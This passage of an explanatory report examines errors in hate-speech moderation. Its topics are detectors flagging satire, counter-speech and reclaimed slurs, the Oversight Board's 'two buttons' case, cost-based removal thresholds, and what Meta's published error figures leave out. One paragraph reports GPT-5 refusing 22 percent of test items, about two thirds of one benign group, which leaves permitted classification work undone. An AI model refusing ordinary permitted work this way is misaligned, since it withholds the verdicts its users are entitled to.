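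All the examples in the middle group are permitted, so every wrong answer is a false positive. The table shows how often each model flagged these examples, first on its own and then as the judge in a debate between a prosecutor and a defender. It also shows recall on all the hateful examples in the dataset.

| Model | Middle group flagged, alone | Middle group flagged, with debate | Recall, alone | Recall, with debate |
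|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 27% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 13% | 68% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 26% | 93% | 86% |

On their own, these models got 91 to 95 percent of the easy examples right, yet GPT-5 flagged about half of the middle group as hateful. The debate reduced these false positives for every model. It also reduced recall for GPT-4o and Gemini, which suggests that the defender's arguments sometimes led the judge to clear hateful memes. Both GPT-5 models had fewer false positives and higher recall, so a platform can sometimes flag less counter-speech without missing more hate.

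The figures leave out refusals, and GPT-5 refused 22 percent of all test examples. When Sun and colleagues asked it to name the type of hate, it refused about two thirds of the examples in which both the text and image look hateful but the combination is harmless. Some of the clearest cases of satire and condemnation would therefore get no verdict. The debate cut the refusals in this group from 44 to 8.

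Some captions in this group are synthetic. They oppose a hateful image, give it an innocent context or speak from the victim's point of view, perhaps more clearly than real users would. Such posts would also be far rarer on a platform than in the test. Models newer than GPT-5 may handle them better.

*MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari, 2026), a study from Nepal, tested several small models trained on 1,068 real memes, mostly from the period around a national election. Satirical memes made up 52 percent of the best model's false positives. According to the paper, the model detected the hostility in the pictures but not the comic or sarcastic intention.

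Wagle and colleagues do not report the number of false positives. About 350 of the memes were permitted, and the model flagged 27 percent of the permitted memes it was tested on, so there were at most about 95 false positives, including at most about 50 satirical memes. The paper also does not report what share of all permitted memes were satirical, which is needed to interpret the 52 percent. If that share were half, the model would be no worse at satire than at anything else, but if it were a tenth, the model would be much worse at satire.

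A model that used only the text flagged 41 percent of the permitted memes, and adding the image reduced this to 27 percent. Satire made up half of the remaining errors, as would be expected if combining text and image helps a model identify a meme's message but not whether its author is sincere.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing the n-word, the homophobic f-word or the b-word. The posts come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a dataset in which at least five members of the relevant community judged each post. The community members considered about 59 percent of the uses reclaimed.

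The systems agreed poorly with the community. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Calling every use reclaimed would have been right 59 percent of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both when given added definitions. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, at near or below chance for nearly every system, so the errors may fall most heavily on Black users.

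One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it to screen chatbot conversations, not social media posts. The annotators also had an advantage, because the researchers told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often does not know. The same sentence can be friendly from one person and an attack from another, so no detector can classify both uses correctly from the words alone.

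Telling a system to allow reclaimed language is not enough to make it reliably distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. When Chance and Chang added such an instruction to the policy that Google's ShieldGemma applies, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The instruction lowered the model's estimates for slurs in general and only slightly improved its ability to tell the two uses apart.

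*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimated from a tweet and the user's profile whether the author was LGBTQ+, then used that estimate to judge slurs in Italian and Spanish tweets. It did about as well as a standard text classifier. Even a more accurate version would require a platform to guess its users' sexual orientation, which could harm people who keep it private.

All of this evidence concerns text. For memes, the closest resource is PrideMM, which *MemeCLIP* (2024) introduced with separate labels for hate, target, stance and humor. Researchers could use the stance labels to check whether a detector flags memes that support LGBTQ+ people, but PrideMM has no label for reclaimed slurs. General-purpose models do not always over-flag memes with LGBTQ+ themes. In a test by Mei and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged very few harmless PrideMM memes, but it also missed most of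 the hateful ones.

### The "two buttons" meme

People make the same mistakes. The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* decision concerns a comment that a Facebook user in the United States posted in December 2020. The comment adapts a well-known cartoon of a sweating man who cannot decide which of two red buttons to press. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button reads "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it."

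Another user reported the comment, and two human moderators reviewed it. One found that it broke the rule against hate speech, and the other found that it broke the rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the cruel and insensitive content rule. When the commenter appealed, Facebook upheld the removal under the hate speech rule instead but did not tell the commenter about the change.

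Facebook judged the two statements separately and found that only the second broke its rules, by calling an ethnic group criminals. It then considered whether the user was condemning the statements, and decided that the sweating figure could just as well be embracing them.

A majority of the Board disagreed because people use the two-buttons format to expose contradictions, and these statements contradict each other, since nobody can have deserved something that never happened. Because the flag replaces the character's face, the majority read the meme as accusing the Turkish government of both denying the genocide and justifying it. The user had also put a "thinking face" emoji, often used sarcastically, before the meme. The majority ordered Facebook to restore the comment and warned that satire would lose some of its effect if people had to declare their intentions.

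To judge this meme correctly, a moderator needs to know the cartoon format, Turkey's position on the genocide, and what the flag stands for in the picture. The Oversight Board doubted that moderators had the time and resources to assess satire. The moderators' rules were also unclear. Facebook had dropped an exception for humor in 2020 and kept a narrower one for satire, but had not included the satire exception in its public rules on hate speech.

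A minority of the Board thought that the user might really agree with the statements, and that satire must at least make its target clear. Since the Board itself was divided, a meme like this might have been left out of Hateful Memes, which excludes disputed cases. When a platform trains its detector on moderators' decisions, however, each piece of satire they wrongly remove trains the detector to remove more.

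The Board recommended that Meta publish the satire exception, give moderators time to consult local experts, and let users say in an appeal that an exception applies. On its page *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), which includes its June 2021 response, Meta promised new guidelines for satire that only regional and specialist teams would use at first. Meta said it could not immediately extend such assessments to all moderators because sending more possible satire to specialists might delay the most severe cases.

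Meta later added satire to its public rules. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), users appealing under any rule have been able to explain their posts since August 2023 on Facebook and November 2023 on Instagram. These explanations give reviewers information that the post may lack, but only after Meta has removed the post and the user has appealed. Meta reported carrying out only part of the recommendation on reviewing satire, according to a later Board decision in CYRILLA, a legal database.

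### Hate presented as a joke

Detectors also make the opposite mistake and accept a hateful meme because it looks like a joke. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a meme that mocks a child with cancer. LLaVA-7B called it a "harmless joke", and Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2 also described it as humorous and did not flag it. Another meme puts the words "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Qwen2 identified the border agent and the probable immigrants and described the caption as humorous or ironic, but it did not identify the family as the target and classified the meme as not hateful.

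Humor is therefore a poor indicator of whether a meme is hateful. The experts and comedians Meta consulted suggested looking at the target, because true satire does not "punch down". By this test, the two-buttons meme is satire if it mocks the government, but not if it mocks the Armenians. But a detector first has to identify the target, which is often the hardest part of understanding satire.

A blanket exemption for posts labeled "satire" would be easy to exploit. Suppose a detector flags 900 hateful posts and 100 satirical ones, and the label appears on 9 of the hateful posts and 60 of the satirical ones. The exemption would spare those 60 satirical posts and let only 9 hateful ones through. But once hateful users learn about the exemption, they can add the label too. If half of the hateful posts carry it, 450 of them get through, while the number of satirical posts spared is still 60.

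People who post hate can also easily copy quotation marks, emojis and phrases such as "look what these people are saying". Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can hide their own views by appearing only to mention someone else's words, and that an exemption for counter-speech might let harmful posts spread in that form.

Users' behavior outside a meme may be harder to fake. For example, when critics objected to the Squidward meme about the Holocaust, its author's replies undermined the later claim that it was a parody.

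## What does each kind of error cost, and who bears it?

An exemption for satire or counter-speech prevents some wrong removals but also lets some hateful posts through. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A wrong removal mainly hurts the person who posted and the people who would have seen the post, while a missed hateful post mainly hurts the group it attacks. Often the same people bear both harms, because members of attacked groups also post about the hate they face.

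### Lost posts, lost accounts and silence

Techdirt's *Impossible Content Moderation Dilemmas* describes an activist named Wysinger who shared a friend's post about racism on Facebook and added that "White men are so fragile". Facebook deleted her post within 15 minutes and threatened a 72-hour ban if she posted it again. A rule that protects all races equally might cover her sentence, so the deletion was not clearly an error. Wysinger concluded that Black people risk losing their posts and accounts when they discuss racism on Facebook, and that risk also harms people who have never had a post removed.

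Losing an account is much worse than losing a post, since the owner may also lose contacts, an audience and years of photographs. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Oversight Board saw "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts. That December the Board took up another case, about a disabled Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders in its profile picture, according to its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

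People may also post less after a removal. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analyzed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They used the drop in a user's number of posts to estimate the probability that the user was self-censoring. A user who went from 19 posts in the period before the removal, including the removed one, to 3 in the period after it would get a probability of about 50 percent. Self-censorship was strongest when the explanation came from an anonymous "modteam" account and weakest when it came from a bot, so automated removal is not necessarily the most discouraging kind. The study does not separate wrongful removals from justified ones, and many Reddit removals concern matters such as formatting, which may affect people differently from an accusation of hate speech.

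Some self-censorship could occur even if a detector made no mistakes. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) use an economic model of a platform whose users dislike content from the other political side. In the model, removing only toxic posts, whatever their politics, can still lead the political minority to create less non-toxic content. This theoretical result suggests that counting wrong removals may not capture all of moderation's harm to speakers.

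### When the removed post was fighting hate

If a platform wrongly removes counter-speech, it may also lose the effect the post would have had on hateful users. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, measured this effect in an experiment with 2,102 racist or xenophobic tweets from users in the United States. They randomly assigned the senders to receive no reply, a reply expressing disapproval, or one of three kinds of reply encouraging them to see things from the minority's perspective. One kind asked senders to compare their behavior with their own experiences of being attacked online.

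After a perspective reply, 8.7 percent of senders deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1 percent without a reply. After a reply that only expressed disapproval, 6.6 percent did, but the difference from no reply could be due to chance. The tweets also averaged 0.9 likes after a perspective reply instead of 2.0, though this result is less certain after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.3 percent of the senders' posts instead of 0.6 percent, but this difference could also be due to chance.

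At these rates, it takes about 28 perspective replies to get one additional hateful tweet deleted. If a platform wrongly removed 1,000 such replies before anyone read them, about 36 hateful tweets would stay up that their senders would otherwise have deleted.

Results were more encouraging in an earlier experiment, described in the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, where people who received an empathy-inducing reply went on to post about a third fewer racist or xenophobic comments than the control group. Humorous replies had no consistent effect, which matters for memes. But *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, found that sarcasm can improve a discussion, especially when organized extreme groups take part. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the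 least hate. These replies weren't randomly assigned, so the discussions may also have differed in other ways.

Counter-speech can also backfire. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, senders of xenophobic messages answered the counter-speech replies 418 times. They apologized in 13 answers, and in 180 they repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) warns that hateful users may feel coerced and hold their beliefs more firmly. The average benefit of counter-speech is therefore weak evidence of what a particular removed post would have achieved.

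### What missed hate does to people

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 55 studies published up to 2021. The table shows some of its estimates in standard deviations. An effect of 0.5, for example, means the exposed group's average was half a standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Effect of exposure to hate | Studies |
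|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 1.1 | 2 experimental |
| Negative attitudes toward the attacked groups | 0.41 | 8 experimental |
| Trust between groups | −0.31 | 2 experimental |
| Violent behavior offline | 0.47 | 2 correlational |

The effect on depressive symptoms is large, but one of the two studies behind it was a thesis with 69 participants and no random assignment. The link with violence is even weaker evidence, because violent people may seek out hateful material. Only 10 of the 55 studies clearly exposed members of a minority, so the review has more evidence on bystanders than on the people under attack.

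*Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* concerns Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander adults aged 18 to 29. In earlier research, people in these groups reported depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts after experiencing racism online. The study also raises the possibility that young adults who already have suicidal thoughts spend more time online, so some of the association could run in the opposite direction.

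Hate may also drive people out of public debate. Evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which from 2018 allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, estimate that the law increased the number of users on the affected platforms by 8.1 percent. They compared those platforms with others, in Germany and abroad. The increase would make sense if hate had been keeping people away, but the data do not show whether the new users belonged to attacked groups.

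### Does online hate lead to violence?

The German law also provides some of the best evidence on violence. Jiménez Durán and colleagues used Facebook followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) to measure how much anti-refugee content people in each municipality were likely to see. After the law, anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 percent for each standard deviation increase in AfD followers per resident. A separate comparison of Germany with a weighted combination of other countries suggests that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

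The fall was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and attitudes toward refugees did not improve. Jiménez Durán and colleagues therefore think the law worked partly by making attacks harder to coordinate. If so, a missed post that helps people organize may be far more dangerous than one that only repeats a prejudice.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between seeing hate and behaving violently, because places with many and few AfD followers had similar trends before the law. But it is not a randomized experiment, and another change in Germany at the same time could explain part of the result. Madriaza and colleagues found no clear effect of online hate on hate-crime rates, but they could combine only two studies of that question. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, conclude that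 online hate does affect behavior offline and recommend clear, narrow rules based on existing law.

None of this shows how much harm one missed meme does. The German estimates describe a law that changed the treatment of a huge number of posts, so dividing 250 crimes by the number of removals would not give the harm done by each post. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also did not measure how much legitimate speech the law suppressed. A fine for missed hate makes such suppression worse, because the platform pays for its misses while wrong removals mostly harm its users.

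### Reach, severity, speed and appeals

Missing a hateful post and wrongly removing an acceptable one both usually do more harm when the post would reach more people. Severity mostly affects the harm from a miss, since a call to burn down a mosque can do more damage than a stale joke about its members. But it can also make a wrong removal more harmful. If someone reposts the call to warn worshippers, removing the warning could put them in danger.

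Platforms need to correct errors quickly because most posts get most of their views early. Suppose a meme gets half of its remaining views every six hours. After a day, only a sixteenth of its views, about 6 percent, are still to come. If the platform wrongly removes the meme at the start and restores it a day later, the author recovers only that 6 percent. If the meme is hateful and the platform takes a day to remove it, the platform prevents only 6 percent of the views.

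An appeal can still clear the author's record, but it helps only those who appeal and win. Suppose a wrong removal causes 10 units of harm if it is permanent and 4 if the platform reverses it. If the platform restores 30 percent of wrongly removed posts, the average harm is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10, or 8.2 units. Appeals against misses are also a burden, because someone, often a member of the attacked group, has to see the post and then argue about it.

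### The expected-cost rule

Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, c_FN the cost of a false negative, and p the probability that a post is hateful. If the platform removes the post, it makes an error only if the post is permitted, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c_FP. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Removal is better when

(1 − p)c_FP < p·c_FN

Adding p·c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p(c_FP + c_FN), so the platform should act when

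p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold for acting on a meme depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false negative costs four times as much as a false positive, the platform should act when the probability that the meme is hateful is above 0.2. If a false positive costs nine times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 0.9.

For a whole platform, with prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F, the expected cost per post is

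π(1 − R)c_FN + (1 − π)F·c_FP

The earlier example of 40 hateful and 60 permitted memes shows how the choice of costs changes which threshold is best. Multiplying the errors at each threshold by their costs gives these totals:

| Threshold | False negatives | False positives | Total cost at 1 to 4 | Total cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 40 | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 3 | 83 | 47 |
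| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 46 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 15 | 31 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 30 | 38 | 272 |

At 1 to 4, the threshold with the lowest weighted error is 0.4, although the rule gives 0.2. They differ because the detector's scores are not calibrated and so cannot be used as p. Only 2 of the 17 memes that score between 0.2 and 0.4 are hateful (12 percent), which is too few to justify flagging them. At 9 to 1, flagging nothing gives a lower weighted error than any threshold in the table, because the rule requires more than 90 percent of flagged memes to be hateful and only 87 percent are, even among those that score above 0.8.

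The rule therefore assumes calibrated probabilities, including a correction for how rare hate is on the platform. Calibration may also fail when the posts change. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) trained three text classifiers, calibrated two of them, and calculated which decisions to hand over to people. When they counted only the costs of errors and of waiting for a person, the best policy handed over 20 to 32 percent of tweets from the dataset used for training. It handed over at least 98 percent of tweets from another dataset, because the classifiers were so often confident and wrong about them.

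### Removing, reviewing or leaving a post

Most platforms can also have a person review the meme. Suppose that a review costs 1, a miss costs 5 and a wrong removal costs 10, and that reviewers are quick and always right. The table shows the expected cost of each action.

| Probability that the post is hateful | Leave it up | Send it to review | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 1 | 9.5 |
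| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Reviewing a permitted post costs 1, while leaving a hateful post up costs 5, which is 4 more than reviewing it. Review is therefore worthwhile when the probability that a post is hateful is above 0.2. Removing a permitted post costs 10, which is 9 more than reviewing it, while reviewing a hateful post costs 1 that automatic removal would have saved. Automatic removal is therefore worthwhile only when the probability is above 0.9.

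The platform needs two thresholds. Removing everything above 0.2 would raise the expected cost of a post with a 50 percent chance of being hateful from 1 to 5, and doing nothing below 0.9 would raise it to 2.5.

The range of probabilities that calls for human review depends on how many people a post would reach. If it would reach ten times as many people, so that a miss costs 50 and a wrong removal costs 100, the platform should review it whenever the probability that it is hateful is between 0.02 and 0.99. Without reviewers, the removal threshold would be 0.67 at either level of reach, because the ratio of the two costs is the same. Wide reach is therefore a reason for more human review, but not by itself a reason to remove more or fewer posts.

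A shortage of reviewers has the opposite effect. If each review costs 2 because it displaces another one, the range for the original post shrinks to 0.4 to 0.8. Slow review is also less useful, because a hateful post left up while it waits may do most of its harm before anyone decides. Hiding the post during the wait would prevent that harm, but innocent users would suffer most of the harm of a wrong removal.

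### Can anyone put numbers on these costs?

The rule also assumes that the harms are comparable, which many people would deny. No obvious unit could measure both a suppressed joke and a refugee's fear of attack. Adding up harms also ignores who bears them, so many small losses to otherwise safe users can outweigh one severe loss to someone who is already a target.

Lammerts and colleagues tried to measure the costs by asking social media users how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets. Users could answer with any number, and the researchers rescaled the answers. On average, wrongly flagging a permitted tweet scored −16.7 and missing a hateful one scored −28.1. Weighting the errors by these values gives a threshold of 16.7/44.8, or 0.37. Answers from a different group, who used a fixed 100-point scale, imply a threshold of 0.45.

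These results are a weak basis for a policy. Only 68 people used each scale in the main survey, and the paper's discussion contradicts its own numbers by claiming that users mind wrongful moderation more than missed hate. The threshold also depends on what counts as a loss. Users gave 36.3 points for correctly leaving a permitted tweet alone and 18.2 for correctly flagging a hateful one. If the loss from an error also includes the points that a correct decision would have earned, the threshold rises to 0.53.

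People's views also depend on the penalty and the country. According to the University of Mannheim, more than 95 percent of survey respondents in Germany supported restricting extreme hate speech on platforms, but only two thirds supported far-reaching sanctions for it. In the United States, respondents were split about evenly on such sanctions. Using one survey-based ratio for every action and country would misrepresent many of these people's views.

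The usual reply is that a platform cannot avoid choosing a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if it never states one. If it removes posts above a calibrated probability t and leaves the rest up, it acts as if a wrong removal were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, and 0.95 implies that a wrong removal is 19 times as bad.

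This reply is right about consistency, but it does not show that any particular ratio is fair. Someone who thinks innocent people have a right not to be silenced could refuse to trade one kind of error against the other. They might instead require that at least nine in ten removals be correct, and catch as much hate as possible within that limit. Their threshold would still imply a ratio, but they would not regard it as a measure of how much an innocent person's speech is worth.

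People often don't need exact numbers. If they agree only that a wrong removal is two to nine times as bad as a miss, the removal threshold lies between 0.67 and 0.9. They can agree to remove posts that score above that range and leave up those that score below it, and argue only about the ones in between.

### The dispute over Meta's January 2025 change

Meta made a change of this kind when it decided to accept more misses in return for fewer wrong removals. Zuckerberg (2025) presented the decision in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* as a return to the company's roots in free expression. Meta did not publish how it weighs the two errors, but raising a removal threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, for example, would imply that a wrong removal is 19 times as bad as a miss, rather than 4 times. Meta still searches automatically for the most severe violations, which also fits the rule because missing those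 does the most harm. For other violations it waits for reports, so users take on part of the work and have to see a hateful post before they can report it.

Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time. The expected-cost formula cannot settle whether that was right, because relaxing a rule can turn a miss into a correct decision without changing the post's effect on the people it attacks.

Free-speech advocates welcomed Meta's changes. The American group FIRE said they closely matched its recommendations and would reduce false positives in automatic flagging. Inserra (2025), a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, called them praiseworthy in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was more guarded. EFF (2025) was glad that Meta had recognized the mistakes of automated moderation, and pointed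 to reports that some of those mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the looser restrictions uniformly, not only to contentious topics in American politics.

Critics thought Meta gave too little weight to the targets of hate speech. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* called Meta's policy change a serious threat to human rights. According to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025), Oversight Board co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt was "very concerned" about the change's effect on LGBTQ+ people, because hate speech can lead to harm offline. The Board nevertheless let the anti-trans posts in that case stay up.

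In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board also objected that Meta announced the changes hastily and did not make public whether it had first examined their effects on human rights. Meta has committed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies are supposed to identify such effects and prevent harm.

### Necessity and proportionality

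Human-rights law offers another way to judge a removal. A restriction on speech must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights. It must also be necessary, meaning no milder measure would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning it is not excessive for what it achieves. The Board applies these standards to Meta, although they were written for governments.

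In the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, a majority favored removing two anti-migrant posts. One, from a Polish political party, used racist terminology, and the other portrayed immigrants as gang rapists. The majority found removal necessary and proportionate because the posts added to the risk of violence and discrimination before an election in which immigration was a major issue. The same words might have been less dangerous at another time, so the majority was in effect estimating the harm of a miss from its context.

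Under the necessity requirement, a platform should do more than compare removing a post with leaving it up. It should also consider whether a warning, reduced distribution or some other measure would be enough. There is some evidence that hate can be reduced without removals. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Fraiberger, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 73,136 users in Nigeria who had previously engaged with hate speech. Video messages from Nigerian celebrities reduced hate content by 2.5 to 5.5 percent over 20 weeks, and about three quarters of the reduction lasted for another four months. This reduction is useful, but most of the hate remained, so the trial does not show that removal is unnecessary for the most dangerous posts.

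Proportionality still requires someone to weigh the two harms, and people can disagree about the result, as they can about a cost ratio. But the weighing must consider who is affected, which a single average does not. The Board recommended that Meta identify how the January changes might harm immigrants, in particular refugees and asylum seekers. Meta lists its response as "Assessing Feasibility" on its page *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*. The removal and error figures Meta has published since the change cannot replace such an assessment, because a count of mistakes does not show who was harmed by them.

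## What do platforms' published error figures show, and what do they leave out?

In December 2025 Meta first published its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. The figure covers hate speech, spam, nudity and all other violations together. Meta also publishes figures on hate speech alone, but these count removals, views and appeals, and none is an error rate.

### One removal in ten

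Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives an enforcement precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91 and 92 percent by the end of the first half of 2026.

Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content in the same quarter of 2025. About one removal in ten could still have been wrong, because that rate is a share of removals, not of all content. If Meta removes 900 of 100,000 posts and 90 of those removals are wrong, the mistakes make up 10 percent of removals but only 0.09 percent of posts. The smaller figure is low mainly because nearly all posts are things like holiday photos, which no detector would remove. The risk of losing a post could be much higher for someone who posts counter-speech.

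Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, almost 53 million in total. Meta gives the total number of posts only as "hundreds of billions". If it was 200 billion, the false positives were about 0.03 percent of posts.

A platform can make fewer mistakes simply by removing fewer posts, without judging them any more accurately. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a cut of more than 75 percent in weekly mistakes in the United States. A platform that went from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 250 removals with 25 would also cut its mistakes by 75 percent, but its precision would still be 90 percent. Removing fewer posts can also leave more violations up. In the same report, Meta acknowledged that people saw more graphic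 violence on Facebook because of the changes it had made to reduce mistakes.

A short failure may also barely change a quarterly average. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". Suppose 10 of every 100 removals are normally wrong. If false positives double and correct removals stay the same, 20 of every 110 removals are wrong, and precision falls from 90 to 82 percent. If this lasts three days, precision for the whole quarter falls only to 89.7 percent.

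The average could hide poor precision on hate speech in the same way. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that hateful conduct made up 3.9 percent of the posts Facebook removed in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and spam made up 46 percent. If Meta's global removals had the same mix, overall precision would still be 91 percent with half of the hate removals wrong, as long as precision on everything else was 92.7 percent. Hateful memes are an even smaller category, and satirical memes that Meta mistakes for hate are a smaller one still. Meta does not break down its global figure by any of these categories or by language.

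Meta also decides for itself which removals were correct. It removed the "two buttons" meme about the Armenian genocide and upheld the removal on appeal, so by its own standard the removal was correct until the Oversight Board overturned it. An outside group that relabeled a random sample of removals might find a different precision, especially for satire.

### Missed hate and the number of views

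Precision does not measure how much hate a platform misses. For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* tracks prevalence, the number of posts Meta acted on, the "proactive rate", appeals and restorations. The proactive rate is the share of the posts Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported them. It is easy to confuse with recall. If a platform removes 100 of 1,000 hateful posts, and it found 95 of those 100 before anyone reported them, its proactive rate is 95 percent but its recall is 10 percent.

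The number of removals is also a poor measure of misses. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that in the first enforcement report after Meta's January 2025 changes, Facebook had acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018. The drop could mean that Facebook made fewer wrong removals or that it missed more hate. Meta had also relaxed its rules, so some posts it would once have removed no longer violated them.

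Prevalence comes closer to measuring misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the company estimates prevalence by labeling samples of content for violations. Meta counts views, so a hateful post that a million people see weighs far more than one that nobody opens. This makes sense as a measure of harm, because a post does harm only when people see it.

Prevalence based on views cannot be used in the precision formula, which requires the share of posts that are hateful. Suppose 10 of 1,000 posts are hateful and get 10 views each, while the other 990 get 100 views each. Hate then makes up 1 percent of posts but only 0.1 percent of views. Prevalence also counts only the hate that remains after moderation. A low figure could mean that users post little hate, that the platform catches most of it, or that the platform shows it to few people.

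Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas in the first half of 2026 and named only nudity and graphic violence as exceptions, so hateful conduct was presumably steady. For 2025, a Meta spokesman said that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). He was responding to a study of threats to US lawmakers by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which had found a jump in racist and gendered abuse on Facebook.

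Both could be right. Comments about lawmakers are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, so abuse of lawmakers could rise sharply with little effect on the overall figure. Comments that Meta's new rules permit also don't count toward prevalence, even if lawmakers find them as abusive as before.

Measured prevalence can change when reviewers label posts differently, even if the posts themselves stay the same. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. It gave similar explanations for increases in 2024 and in the third quarter of 2025. Nudity is fairly easy to recognize, so labels for sarcastic memes probably depend even more on how a company trains its reviewers.

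In March 2026 Meta announced that it would also use AI to measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This could allow larger samples, but measured prevalence would be too low if the AI that labels the samples misses the same hateful posts as the AI that moderates the platform. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sampled views are of hateful posts, and 4 of the 10 are of coded memes that neither system detects. The memes stay up, and measured prevalence is 0.06 percent instead of 0.10 percent. People would have to label part of the sample independently to discover the difference.

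### Why restored posts are a biased sample of errors

Facebook's EU report has some of the most detailed public figures on hateful conduct. They cover January to June 2025.

| | Removed posts | Posts with reduced distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 923,388 | 48,115 |
| Automated | 453,083 | 48,089 |
| Complaints from users | 197,216 | 9,516 |
| Reversed after a complaint | 22,804 | 4,358 |
| Share of complaints that succeeded | 11.6% | 45.8% |

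Facebook restored 2.5 percent of the posts it had removed for hateful conduct, and 11.6 percent of complaints succeeded. Neither figure measures the error rate, because two platforms with very different error rates can publish the same numbers. The table illustrates this with 1,000 removals on each of two invented platforms.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 30 | 100 |
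| Wrong removals that users appeal | 25 | 30 |
| Wrong removals that the platform reverses | 22 | 20 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 189 | 184 |
| Correct removals that the platform reverses | 3 | 5 |
| All appeals | 214 | 214 |
| All restored posts | 25 | 25 |

Both platforms match Facebook's rates of appeal and restoration, but A is wrong in 3 percent of its removals and B in 10 percent. On B, most people whose posts the platform wrongly removed never appeal, and a third of those who do lose. (Facebook's own rates are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern posts it removed in an earlier period.)

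People who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts are removed. A business that depends on its page has more reason to appeal than someone whose joke was removed. Some people appeal even though they know they broke the rules, and others don't know they can appeal. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

Complaints about removals for nudity succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for hateful conduct. Facebook may make fewer mistakes about hate, or those mistakes may be harder to catch on review. A second reviewer can easily see that a picture shows a statue and not a naked person, but a reviewer who doesn't know the joke behind a meme may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

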